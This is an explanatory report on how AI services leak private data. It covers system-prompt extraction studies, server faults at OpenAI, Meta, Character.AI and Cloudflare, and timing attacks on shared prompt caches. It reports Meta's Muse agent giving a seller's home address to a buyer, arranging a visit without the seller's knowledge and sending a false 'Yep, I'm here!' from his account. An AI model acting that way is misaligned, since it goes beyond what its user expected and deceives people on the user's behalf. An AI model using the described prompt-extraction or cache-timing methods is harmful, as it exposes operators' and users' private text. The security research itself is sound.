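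*Just Ask* (2026) describes a January study in which an automated agent recovered system prompts from all 41 models it tried, in an average of 2.8 conversation turns. Simple approaches were enough in 86% of the successes, and only the leading proprietary models required more elaborate ones. The difference between this 100% and the 82% from November does not show that models improved, because the two studies tested different models and the gist of some instructions is easier to obtain than an exact string.

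Finished products have done no better than bare models. Serpa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs vulnerable to prompt extraction. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions. They also cite a 2023 attack to which 31 of 36 commercial applications were vulnerable, though that figure includes misuse other than prompt theft.

### Should the prompt be a secret?

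Some companies treat the system prompt as a trade secret, because an operator may have spent months refining text that a competitor could copy in minutes. *Module 7*, a training course from the security company F5, compares the impact of a leaked prompt to that of leaked source code. Interest in other companies' prompts is high. According to Serpa and colleagues, public collections on the code-sharing site GitHub contain prompts from Cursor, Devin, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, and have attracted over 137,000 stars, the site's form of bookmark.

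OWASP takes the other position, that a prompt should contain nothing that must stay secret. One of its arguments is that even if the model never recites the prompt, attackers can work out many of the rules by using the product and watching what it refuses to do. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has been told that customers may transfer at most $5,000 a day. Knowing the limit helps an attacker only if the bank relies on the chatbot, rather than the payment system, to enforce it.

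A system prompt is harder to keep secret than source code, because the model has to read the prompt while it talks to customers, whereas a company can keep its source code on machines that customers never reach. US law protects a trade secret only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. Instructing the model not to reveal its prompt seems a weak measure, since most models will disobey when users press them, but an operator can add others, such as a filter that blocks replies containing the prompt.

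The two positions concern different harms, so they conflict less than they appear to. Secrecy helps an operator worried about copying, since even an imperfect barrier delays a rival. It gives almost no protection against intruders, because one person who obtains a password can post it for everyone. OWASP is right about what belongs in a prompt, and an operator can follow its advice without publishing the wording.

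A few companies publish their system prompts. xAI began posting Grok's on GitHub in May 2025, after an unauthorized change made the chatbot bring up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations on X. According to techyes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*, xAI and Anthropic were then among the few major AI companies to make their prompts public.

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can follow what it tells its model. Willison (2025), a programmer's weblog, traced the edits xAI made to Grok's prompt in July 2025, after Grok had started giving its surname as "Hitler". In one edit, xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity. That same month, however, Willison noted that Grok 4 Heavy, a version that spends longer on each question, would not reveal its system prompt. Outsiders also have to rely on the company's claim that the published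 prompt is the one in use, and getting the model to reveal its prompt is one of the few ways to check.

### The same prompt, leaked by a website

In August 2025, 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that the Grok chatbot's website was exposing the instructions for its personas, including a doctor, a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime companion. Another persona had instructions to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world. TipRanks' *Grok’s Various Role-Play Personalities Have Been Exposed Publicly* adds that the news site TechCrunch confirmed the exposure.

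Nobody had to persuade Grok to reveal these prompts, so even a perfectly discreet model would not have prevented the disclosure. If xAI did not mean its servers to send the prompts to visitors' browsers, this was an infrastructure-level failure, like the flaw in Open WebUI described earlier. If the site's builders put the prompts there on purpose, perhaps because the page needed them to start a conversation, the servers worked as built and the case is disclosure by design. Under the rule, accidentally uploading a prompt to a public code repository is also disclosure by design, because the model and the servers both behaved correctly.

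Incident databases can obscure how a leak happened. OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025), an entry in the organisation's public list of AI incidents, carries an AI-generated explanation that attributes the harm to "the AI system's outputs". That explanation does not describe how the prompts got out, though it may fit the personas, whose replies could mislead people.

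The same prompts could also leak through the model, so removing them from the website would not have stopped Grok from reciting them.

### Private data told to the wrong person

An assistant often holds private data for good reason. Suppose Alice's assistant has read a client's medical letter to help with an insurance claim. It should include the diagnosis in the claim, but not in a message telling the client's landlord that a meeting has moved. The data and the assistant's right to read it are the same in both cases, so the model cannot decide what to disclose from a label such as "private" alone.

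Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. The theory describes any disclosure by five things: who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. The terms might be that a doctor keeps a patient's confidence, or that the recipient needs the information for a task the person has requested. Changing any of the five can make a proper disclosure improper.

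Software permissions usually determine whether a program may open a mailbox or send a message, but not whether a particular fact in the mailbox belongs in a particular message. They can also be very broad. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) that an agent with access to a credit card account immediately has the whole transaction history. The user may later withdraw the access, but cannot take back what the agent has already seen. Mireshghallah and Li report that an update in July 2025 gave Gemini access to data from users' phone, messaging and WhatsApp apps, whether or not the setting that saves their Gemini activity was on.

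With access this broad, the model has to do much of the work of deciding what to disclose. It has to infer the norms from a context that may not state them, and people disagree about norms even when they know all the facts. Too much caution also makes an assistant less useful, because one that never reveals an address cannot arrange a delivery. A model can make the wrong disclosure through poor judgment or because of a hidden instruction in something it reads.

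### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. As an experiment, he let Muse, Meta's new AI agent, handle the buyers. Sataua reports that within a day Muse had agreed to a deal, given a buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb's knowledge. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse sent a message from Robb's account saying "Yep, I'm here!" even though Robb was out.

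In early coverage on 28 September, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authority that Robb had already given it.

EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) gives the fullest account of the permissions. Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location and asked it to handle inquiries. He had chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, so Muse could reply without asking each time. He assumed it would still check with him before accepting an offer or inviting anyone over. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission also covered a reply template containing the address.

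These details decide how to classify the leak. The buyer could have received the identical message under three different arrangements:

| What the user had arranged | What went wrong | Class of leak |
|---|---|---|
| He supplied the address for pickups but required approval for each message | The software sent the message without asking him | Infrastructure-level failure |
| He allowed automatic replies but supplied the address only for his own deliveries | The model reused the address for a purpose he had not intended | Model-level failure |
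| He allowed automatic replies and supplied the address for pickups | He did not realize that the two together let a stranger come to his home | Disclosure by design |

Robb's account fits the third arrangement most closely. Contextual integrity helps explain why the disclosure still feels wrong. Sellers on Marketplace routinely give buyers an address, so the sender, the recipient and the information were all ordinary, but one of the usual terms was missing, that the seller knows a visitor is coming. A considerate human assistant with the same authority would probably have told Robb, and anyone who counts that as part of perfect discretion could fairly call this a model-level failure.

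David Singleton, an executive at Meta, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". That could be true and still not answer Robb's complaint, which was about what the controls allowed. According to Techlicious, Muse runs on an isolated virtual machine, and a second system called Sentinel reviews every internet request before it goes out. Such protections are designed to stop an agent from acting without permission, but Robb had permitted Marketplace replies. Techlicious also reports that Muse notifies the user before anything sensitive happens. Meta evidently did not consider this invitation sensitive enough to need a separate confirmation, although EconoTimes says the company describes separate checks for purchases and for sending email.

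Robb says Meta plans to make the permission prompt clearer, which should help users who read it. A separate confirmation before Muse shares a home address or agrees to a visit would also protect users who skip the prompt. Neither change involves retraining the model or repairing a faulty server.

The false message at the door was a separate failure, of honesty rather than confidentiality. Telling the truth would also have been risky, because a stranger would have learned that Robb was not at home.

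A later allegation against Muse is harder to explain by permissions. On 23 November 2026, Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced a multi-state investigation into reports that the agent may have shown people other users' personal details, including bank balances. According to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), Knudsen's office has given Meta 30 days to hand over documents. The request also covers any profile that Muse creates "for every person in the user's life". If a balance came from such a profile, Muse may have found it in messages the user was entitled to read, such as an email from a relative, and the dispute would be about norms. If it came from a stranger's account, the user's permission could not have justified the disclosure, and investigators would need to find out how the data crossed from one account to another.

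## Server faults that give one user another user's data

A server can give one user's data to another without the model being involved. To handle many users quickly, servers share connections, memory and caches among them. If the software doesn't correctly track whose data is in these shared resources, the next user may receive it. A server can also store records correctly but send them to anyone who requests them, because it has no code to check who owns them. Companies have confirmed both kinds of fault in chat assistants.

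### The ChatGPT fault of March 2023

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their sidebars. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says a bug leaked sensitive ChatGPT user data*, users posted screenshots on Reddit, and OpenAI took the service offline for nearly ten hours.

OpenAI published a detailed explanation that Friday. Its servers kept frequently needed account data in Redis, a fast cache, so that they did not have to query the main database for every request. They connected to Redis through an open-source library called redis-py, which kept a shared pool of open connections. Each request took a connection from the pool, sent a query to Redis, read the reply and returned the connection for another request to use.

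Redis replies to the commands on a connection in the order they arrive, and its replies aren't labelled with the user they concern. The library relied on that order to match replies to commands, which works as long as every request waits for its reply. The fault occurred when the server cancelled a request after sending the command but before reading the reply. The library then returned the connection to the pool with the reply still unread.

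Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol use ChatGPT within moments of each other, and their requests happen to use the same connection. Alice closes the page almost as soon as she opens it, so the server cancels her request.

| User | What the server asked Redis for | What the server read | What remained in the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Alice's chat titles | Nothing | Alice's chat titles |
| Bob | Bob's chat titles | Alice's chat titles | Bob's chat titles |
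| Carol | Carol's payment details | Bob's chat titles | Carol's payment details |

Bob asks for his chat titles and sees Alice's. The server detects no error because the answer is a list of titles, which is the type of data Bob requested. Carol asks for her payment details and gets an error message, because the server receives Bob's chat titles and cannot use them as payment details. If she had asked for her chat titles instead, she would have seen Bob's. OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), the public record of the flaw, describes this as an "off-by-one" error, since each answer goes to the request after the one it belongs to.

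OpenAI says most cases ended like Carol's, with an error that forced the user to try again. Data leaked only if the leftover answer happened to be the type of data the next request was for. The variety of data in the cache therefore gave users some accidental protection. If the cache had held only chat titles, every leftover answer would have looked valid.

The mechanism also explains why the data in the sidebar belonged to strangers who were using ChatGPT at about the same time. A response could be left in a connection only if someone had just requested it, so the fault did not expose the chats of people who weren't using ChatGPT then.

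### What the fault exposed

OpenAI said that, besides chat titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in another user's history if both users were active around the same time. It also found that the fault may have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time that day.

A subscriber who opened the subscription management page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, card expiry date and the last four digits of the card number. OpenAI's servers also sent some subscription confirmation emails to the wrong people, and these included the card type and last four digits. Full card numbers were never exposed.

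The 1.2% is a share of the subscribers active in a nine-hour window, although Engadget reported it as a share of all Plus subscribers. It counts people whose details might have been visible, and OpenAI believed that extremely few of them had their details seen by somebody else. However, OpenAI could not rule out that a few emails had gone to the wrong people before 20 March.

The model had no part in looking up chat titles, displaying a billing page or addressing an email, so changing the model would not have prevented the leaks.

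### Why it happened that night

At 1 a.m. on 20 March, OpenAI changed its server in a way that accidentally caused many more Redis requests to be cancelled. In December 2022, a programmer had already reported a flaw in the redis-py library in the GitHub issue *Connection task cancel doesn't clean up and hangs* (2022). Version 4.4.0 no longer disconnected when a program cancelled a task. The programmer noticed because some automated tests never finished. Nobody's data had appeared in the wrong place, so the report looked like a complaint about a program freezing.

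Such a flaw can go unnoticed because it occurs only when the server cancels a request in the brief interval between sending the question and reading the answer. If this happens once in every million requests, a test that sends 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of triggering it, while a service that handles 100 million requests a day will trigger it about 100 times daily. Most of those cases will produce only an error, which engineers may dismiss as a temporary network problem.

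OpenAI's tests missed another Redis fault for a similar reason. On 15 March, ChatGPT went down after OpenAI moved it to a new Redis cluster with the wrong connection limit. OpenAI explained on its status page that several stages of testing had missed the error because none had used enough connections to reach the limit. The fault didn't leak data, but it shows how a server can pass its tests and fail under the load of real users.

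### Repairing the library and checking the owner

OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch, and they released version 4.5.3 with a fix. A developer with the username drago-balto pointed out in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state* that the fix protected only pipelines, in which a program sends several commands together. A program that sent commands one at a time could still receive someone else's answer. OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023) lists versions 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 as fixing the remaining flaw. An engineer's weblog, selfboot.cn (2023), recounts the many discussions and attempted fixes.

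The original flaw has a low severity score in OSV's record, only 3.7 out of 10. The score reflects how hard the flaw is for an attacker to trigger and how little data each occurrence might reveal. It cannot reflect what a particular company keeps in its cache or how many customers it has. A security team that handled flaws strictly in order of severity might have left this one until last.

OpenAI's most important repair was to add checks in its own software that the data returned by the Redis cache matches the user who requested it. If Bob's request receives a record that belongs to Alice, the server can now discard it. Bob may have to wait or reload the page, but he doesn't see Alice's data.

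An ownership check works regardless of what caused the mix-up. It would have protected a company that installed version 4.5.3 and wrongly believed the problem was fixed, and it should also catch mix-ups caused by similar flaws in other libraries. But it works only if each cached record identifies its owner and programmers add the check wherever the server reads from the cache.

OpenAI also searched its logs for messages that had reached the wrong user, combined several data sources to identify the people affected, and notified those whose payment information might have been exposed. It improved its logging to confirm the fault had stopped, and enlarged the Redis cluster to make connection errors less likely under heavy load.

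### Missing authorization: the Meta AI flaw

After the server has identified Alice, it must still check whether she may see each record she requests. This check is called authorization. A programmer can forget it without anyone noticing, because the service works normally for people who request only their own records.

Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of the security testing firm AppSecure, found such a gap in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users could edit their earlier prompts to get new replies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, a group that trains journalists in digital security, explains that Meta's servers gave each prompt and reply an ID. When Hodkasia changed the ID in a request, the servers returned another user's prompt and the chatbot's reply without checking whether the prompt belonged to him.

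Hodkasia reported the flaw to Meta on 26 December 2024, and Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025. Meta paid him $10,000, according to *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (Dissent, 2025), which relays a report by the news site TechCrunch. The flaw became public only in July 2025. The Pakistani broadcaster Samaa TV quoted Meta's spokesman Ryan Daniels as saying the company had found "no evidence of abuse".

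How reassuring that is depends on what Meta's logs contained. A request for a stranger's prompt would look like any other edit unless the log recorded both the requesting account and the prompt's owner. Software that never compared the two may not have logged them together.

The model could not have prevented this leak. It had written the replies earlier, for the people who asked for them, and the server later copied them from storage. The fix is for the server to check that the requester owns the data, much like the check OpenAI added to its cache. Longer and more random IDs would make other people's prompts harder to find, but anyone who obtained an ID from a log or a browser's history could still use it.

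Unlike the fault at OpenAI, this flaw did not depend on load or timing. Meta's app requested only the user's own prompts, so ordinary users never ran into the flaw, and Meta could not have relied on complaints to reveal it. The llama.cpp flaw described earlier, which let one client restore another's saved conversation, worked just as reliably once someone tried it.

A month before the flaw became public, Meta AI was in the news because users' conversations were appearing in its public Discover feed. Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) explains that users had shared the conversations in the feed, often without realizing that others could see them, whereas the flaw let Hodkasia reach conversations that nobody had shared. Meta denied that the conversations' appearance in the feed was a bug. Under the two-question rule, the feed was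 disclosure by design and the flaw was an infrastructure-level failure.

### Character.AI, December 2024

In December 2024, users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, complained that they had been logged into strangers' accounts. They said they saw chat histories, identifying information and "personas", the profiles users create to represent themselves in conversations. The company confirmed a problem and said it had corrected it quickly, as Victor Tangermann reported for the news site Futurism.

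*Character.AI Discloses Brief User Data Exposure Incident* (Kim, 2024) summarises further details that Character.AI later gave on its blog. The fault occurred while the company was updating the list of featured characters on its homepage, lasted about ten minutes and affected less than 0.01% of users. Others could usually see only one section of a user's account and, if that section was a chat, generally only its first page. Even so, 0.01% is 1,000 people for every ten million users.

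The company described a narrower fault than its users did, but both accounts could be true. Many users found themselves in the account of the same person, named Adrian. According to one post that Tangermann cites, some of them tried to delete Adrian's account and deleted their own instead. If that is right, the server was still identifying them correctly and only showing them the wrong data. A single stored copy of Adrian's page, sent to many visitors, would have this effect and make it look to them as though they had logged in as Adrian. Character.AI has not confirmed this explanation.

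Whatever the exact cause, Character.AI traced the leak to a change to its homepage and ended it by correcting that change, without retraining a model. The company said it had revised its procedures for changing critical infrastructure and added technical controls, but it did not describe a specific safeguard comparable to OpenAI's ownership check.

### When the wrong data passes through the model

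In the cases so far, the leaked text reached the wrong user without passing through the model. A fault at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, shows that a server can also mix up customers' data inside the process that runs the model.

Cloudflare's Workers AI service runs openly available models for other companies. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 replies from one of these models, GLM-5.3, contained data from other customers' recent requests. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) summarises the explanation Cloudflare published on 26 October.

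Cloudflare had configured GLM-5.3 to accept prompts of up to 1,048,576 tokens, but the memory reserved for the first stage of processing had room for only 681,280. SGLang, the open-source program that ran the model, should have refused any prompt too long to fit. It marked such requests as rejected, but a later step checked only whether a request had finished, so the rejected requests continued. The model then read parts of the memory that still held other customers' KV cache, the saved results of processing their text.

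All 155 affected replies were to prompts longer than the 681,280-token limit. Few customers send prompts that long, since they would fill several thick books. The data a customer received depended on whose requests the server had just processed.

Although the model wrote these replies, a more discreet model could not have withheld the strangers' data, because the KV cache had no customer's name attached to show that part of the context came from someone else. GLM-5.3 was the only model on Workers AI that leaked, but Cloudflare's explanation points to the memory setting and the faulty check in SGLang, so another model run in the same way would presumably have leaked too.

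Cloudflare knew before the launch that the memory was smaller than the maximum prompt. Its tests checked that the server returned the right status codes and that replies arrived properly, but not that the replies made sense. The leaking requests returned the normal success code, so these tests could not have distinguished them from healthy ones. Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak on 8 September. Cloudflare declared an incident the next day, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes, and withdrew the model from public use until it had corrected the setting and patched SGLang.

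The reserved memory now holds about 2.04 million tokens, nearly twice the longest permitted prompt. SGLang now rejects prompts that are too long before it moves any data between machines, and Cloudflare compares the memory's capacity with the prompt limit before it launches a model. Either a large enough memory or a working rejection would have prevented this leak, so customers are still protected if one of them fails.

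Customers who relied on Cloudflare's public notices would not have known about the leak for almost seven weeks. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026) preserves a copy of the company's status page from 9 September, which mentioned only errors with GLM-5.3. Cloudflare said it had found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault deliberately. Digital Matters notes that Cloudflare's explanation does not mention contacting the affected customers, whereas OpenAI said it had notified its affected customers within days.

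### Unconfirmed reports

Companies have never publicly explained some reports of users seeing strangers' chats. During an outage of Anthropic's Claude services in June 2026, several developers said on X that requests to Claude had returned replies meant for other people. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), described a screenshot of a user's window showing an article about sport in Colombia that the user had not asked for. The outlet treated the leak as unconfirmed.

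The security company cside argued that such symptoms nearly always come from a small mistake in reusing a shared object, triggered by heavy load or a cancelled request, and cited ChatGPT's 2023 fault as the clearest precedent. An outage is a likely time for such a mistake, because many requests fail or time out. But an irrelevant reply does not prove that another customer asked for it, since a model can produce text unrelated to the question. To confirm a leak, Anthropic would have to find the other customer's request that produced the reply.

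A May 2026 report that ChatGPT's desktop app showed someone a stranger's account is also unconfirmed. If it is accurate, the app may have received the wrong session or the wrong cached account data, but the result could look much the same if another person had stayed logged in on the same computer.

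## Shared prompt caches and what response times reveal

A server can reveal something about a user's prompt without sending any of it to another person. With prompt caching, a reply starts sooner when the request opens with text that the server has already processed. If customers share the cache, one who gets a fast reply can infer that somebody else recently sent the same text. The reply contains none of the other person's data, and the model has behaved correctly.

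### Why providers cache prompts

A server can reuse its saved results only up to the first difference between two requests, because the results for each token depend on all the tokens before it. The savings are still large. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) cites early tests in which caching made processing 1.5 to 10 times faster on GPUs, and notes that OpenAI discounted cached input for its GPT-5 models by 90%.

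Providers usually cache only long prompt openings, often of at least 1,024 tokens, and keep them for five minutes to a day. A short private message can still be cached because it often follows a long public text. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) collected 17 sets of opening instructions from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, all longer than 1,024 tokens. Anyone can reproduce such an opening and add a guess at the private message that follows.

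### What a fast reply gives away

In the simplest case, Bob already has a text and wants to know whether anyone else is using it. He might send what is supposedly a competitor's system prompt, and a fast reply would suggest that it is genuine and in use. He doesn't learn who sent it, though he can make a good guess if only a few customers share the cache. He may not need to time the reply, since many services report how many tokens came from the cache.

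Training the model differently would not stop the leak, because the timing signal comes from work the server has saved. If the provider shares the cache on purpose, its servers are working as built, so the two-question rule classifies the leak as disclosure by design. The leak is an infrastructure-level failure if the provider meant to keep customers' caches separate and failed.

Bob may also be able to recover text he doesn't have. A correct guess at the next word lengthens the match, so he can test one word at a time. There are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible eight-word phrases from a list of 2,048 words, but he needs at most 16,384 guesses if he tests each position separately.

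Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, showed that an attacker can recover another user's prompt through a shared cache. They attacked SGLang, the program involved in the Cloudflare leak, on their own machine. When requests were waiting, SGLang served those with the longest cached match first, so the researchers could tell from the order of the replies which guess was right. They report success rates of 99% when the attacker knew the prompt's template, 98% when the attacker knew what the user had filled in, and 95% when the attacker knew neither. In one case, they used 60 requests to recover the gender, age, weight and height a user had entered in a fitness template.

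These rates count partial recovery as success. When the attacker had no background knowledge, the attack fully recovered only 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial prompt marketplace and partly recovered another 102. One fragment of a word took 4,093 requests to recover. A public service would be harder to attack, because Bob's request may reach a different machine from Alice's. Wu and colleagues notified SGLang's developers, OpenAI, ByteDance and Anthropic. By publication, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem, and the researchers were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

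In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) doubt that such guessing is practical. Many servers match text in blocks of 16 tokens, so an attacker must guess a whole block at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But that figure assumes the attacker knows nothing about the text. If the only unknowns in a block are a patient's sex and age, fewer than 250 combinations are plausible.

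Luo and colleagues worry more about someone who can read the stored KV cache directly. They showed that a person with the cache and the model's weights can reconstruct the user's text. Even services that use confidential computing may keep the cache outside the protected memory for speed. Their defence, KV-Cloak, scrambles the stored numbers and usually adds less than 1% to response time. It doesn't hide timing differences, because the service still responds faster to a cached prompt.

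### What an audit of commercial services found

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. One account sent a long string of random letters, and then another sent a string with the same opening. The researchers compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new strings. Since nobody else would have sent the same random letters, consistently faster replies meant that the two accounts shared a cache. The researchers counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

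Tests detected caching at eight providers, and seven of these shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, customers shared a cache for a model that converts text into numbers for search. Its chat model, GPT-4o mini, shared a cache only within each organisation, which matched OpenAI's documentation. Anthropic, the eighth provider, also shared its cache only within each organisation.

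Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed the affected model.

The researchers could not reconstruct anyone's prompt in practice. They couldn't reliably detect one extra matching token, and they couldn't simply repeat a measurement, because each test put the guess into the cache. The audit therefore established that customers could test for known text, a much smaller leak than the prompt recovery Wu and colleagues achieved on their own machine.

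### How a gateway can undo a provider's separation

Many companies reach models through a gateway, a service that forwards requests to several providers. OpenRouter, one of the largest, reports 10 million users. A gateway often forwards all its customers' requests under its own account. The provider then treats them as coming from one customer and lets them share a cache.

Fahey tested this in November and December 2025 with pairs of accounts at three providers. The results below are for requests from different accounts.

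| Provider | Used directly | Through OpenRouter by default | Through OpenRouter with each customer's own provider account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing detected | Cached text in 100% of tests | No sharing detected |
| Fireworks | No sharing detected | Clear difference in response times | No sharing detected |
| OpenAI | No sharing detected | Cached text in 4.8% of tests | No sharing detected |

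OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access.

Sun and colleagues found the same problem more widely in 2026. None of the five open-source gateway programs they examined gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When two customers shared an account, all five programs let one customer detect the other's cached text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers also looked at 28 heavily used models on OpenRouter. They detected sharing between accounts for 12 and detected no sharing for one. Results for 11 were inconclusive, and they did not test the other four.

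They then recovered an eight-word secret through a commercial gateway. Each word was one of four known options, so there were 65,536 possibilities. Their program got all eight words right, but the whole experiment took 258 requests to recover only 16 bits of information. They estimated that the same method would need 98,370 requests if each word came from a list of 2,048. They found no commercial setting in which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

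A large gateway can't always give each customer a separate cache by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a gateway with more than 100 customers in one organisation has to make some of them share a cache.

### What separate caches cost

The most dependable defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. A user still gets faster responses when continuing a long conversation, because the server can reuse the user's own earlier text. The user loses only the speedup from reusing text that other people have sent.

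The loss from separating caches depends on how much text customers have in common. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that separate caches increased the wait for the first token by 2.3–8.9% for a model with 13 billion weights and by 8.3–38.9% for one with 70 billion. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep many of the benefits of sharing, since different users seldom send the same long opening. That is reasonable for ordinary chats, but coding agents put the same instructions before every request. When Sun and colleagues modelled such requests, complete separation raised the cost of processing prompts to 2.29–3.14 times the cost with a shared cache.

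An operator can get the same separation in a single cache by adding a secret value, called a salt, to the key that identifies each entry. The server computes the key for each block of text from its tokens and the previous block's key, so a different salt at the start changes every later key. If Alice and Bob have different salts, Bob's request can't match Alice's entries even if their texts are identical. A salt slows responses as much as separate caches do, because the server gives up the same reuse.

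The serving program vLLM added an optional salt after a public vulnerability report, CVE-2025-46570. The operator has to choose the salt, because a customer who chose it might copy someone else's. The commercial providers that Sun and colleagues tested do not offer gateways a guaranteed salt. A gateway can instead write a marker into the prompt, but the marker then becomes part of the model's input. In one set of tests on local models, the number of tasks completed correctly fell from 100 out of 100 to 79 with one marker and 85 with another.

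### Sharing only some of the text

Two research systems try to recover the speed lost by keeping caches separate by sharing part of the cache. One of them, SafeKV, by Chu and colleagues, keeps new text private until software has checked it for sensitive content. Compared with separate caches, SafeKV reduced the extra wait for the first token by up to 40.58% and handled up to 2.66 times as many requests.

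CacheSolidarity records who first sent each block of text and restricts further sharing once a second customer has reused it, without examining what the text says. In tests by Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (*CacheSolidarity*, 2026), it reduced response times by up to 30% and reused up to 70% more cached text compared with separate caches. On average, it performed within 5–10% of a fully shared cache.

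Pennas and colleagues also compared the two systems' security. CacheSolidarity protected 96.12% of prompts and SafeKV 96.95%, although the team had to write its own version of SafeKV because the original code was not public. At these rates, a service with a million prompts a day would leave 30,000 to 40,000 unprotected. SafeKV missed indirect clues, such as a person saying they work in the only bakery in town. CacheSolidarity failed when an attacker's first guess was correct, because it restricts a block only after someone else has used it. Pennas and colleagues advise full separation for anyone who needs absolute security.

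### Why hiding a fast reply is not enough

Gu and colleagues suggested that a provider could delay replies to cached prompts so that they take as long as replies to uncached ones. Customers would lose the extra speed, but the provider would still save computing time. In November, *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed that this saved time reveals which prompts were cached.

A server usually processes requests in the order they arrive and never idles while any are waiting. When it skips work on a cached prompt, it starts the requests behind that prompt sooner, even if it delays sending the reply to the cached prompt. In Sun and Xiao's tests, when the first 1,024 tokens of one prompt were cached, all 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker who sent some of those requests can detect the time saved without timing the reply to the cached prompt.

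The measure of success was the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is in the cache minus the probability of answering "cached" when it isn't. The advantage is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection. On one server running vLLM, with realistic traffic at up to half its capacity, an attacker using a single test had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more.

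Even at this accuracy, an attacker who tests many unlikely texts may get mostly false positives. If only one candidate in 1,000 is in the cache, Sun and Xiao's bounds guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results are correct. The attack was also much less effective when requests went to four servers in turn, because a single test often reached the wrong one. Its advantage fell to between 0.02 and 0.11 for a 1,024-token text.

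Adding random delays to every reply is a defence that slows the service considerably. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 on an otherwise idle server required an average delay of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds, or 9 to 16 times the time difference it was hiding. A smaller random variation of about 20 milliseconds, which another group had proposed, left the advantage above 0.98 in most of the tests under load.

Selective sharing still leaks information, because an attacker can detect any text that the cache shares. Sun and Xiao detected the first reuse of another customer's text under CacheSolidarity with an advantage of about 0.98. CacheSolidarity's restrictions also leaked information, because they changed how much of a later request the server could reuse.

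### Can a shared cache be both useful and private?

Sun and Xiao proved a limit on what any such defence can achieve. Let ε be the largest advantage that the defence leaves to an attacker who stays within the service's rate limits. Suppose *k* other customers have sent a text, and Bob's waiting time can vary over a range of *R* seconds. Then

Bob's average gain from their use of the text ≤ *R* × *k* × ε

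This is because Bob could be the attacker, so replacing the text in one customer's requests with random text can change the probability of anything he observes by at most ε. After *k* such replacements, nobody else has sent the text, and Bob has lost all the benefit of sharing it. The probabilities have changed by at most *k*ε in total, so his average wait has changed by at most *R* × *k* × ε.

If three others have sent the text, waiting times vary by up to two seconds, and ε is 0.01, then Bob can gain at most 0.06 seconds on average. If ε is zero, he gains nothing. The provider could still save energy by skipping the work and holding each reply until it would have been ready without sharing. But it can't know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, so it has to add safety pauses. In Sun and Xiao's illustration of a fully loaded server, these pauses used up the time saved by one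 1,024-token match within 0.4 to 50 seconds.

The proof does not rule out harmless sharing. If thousands of customers use the same public coding agent, Bob learns nothing sensitive by detecting its standard instructions. Sun and colleagues propose sharing the public opening of the prompt and adding a customer's salt before the first private token. In their model, this cost only 1.7–2.5% more than full sharing and exposed no private tokens to other customers. The operator has to label the public text correctly and end it at a block boundary so that the last shared block contains no private text.

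The limit also grows with *k*, so it allows a widely used text to speed up many people's requests while revealing little about any one of them. This is harder to achieve in practice. A cache could wait to share a text until a secret, random number of customers had sent it, but Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker with enough accounts could reach that number alone. Sharing can therefore be both useful and private for text whose use is no secret, but for Alice's letter to a client, the provider has to choose between speed and secrecy.

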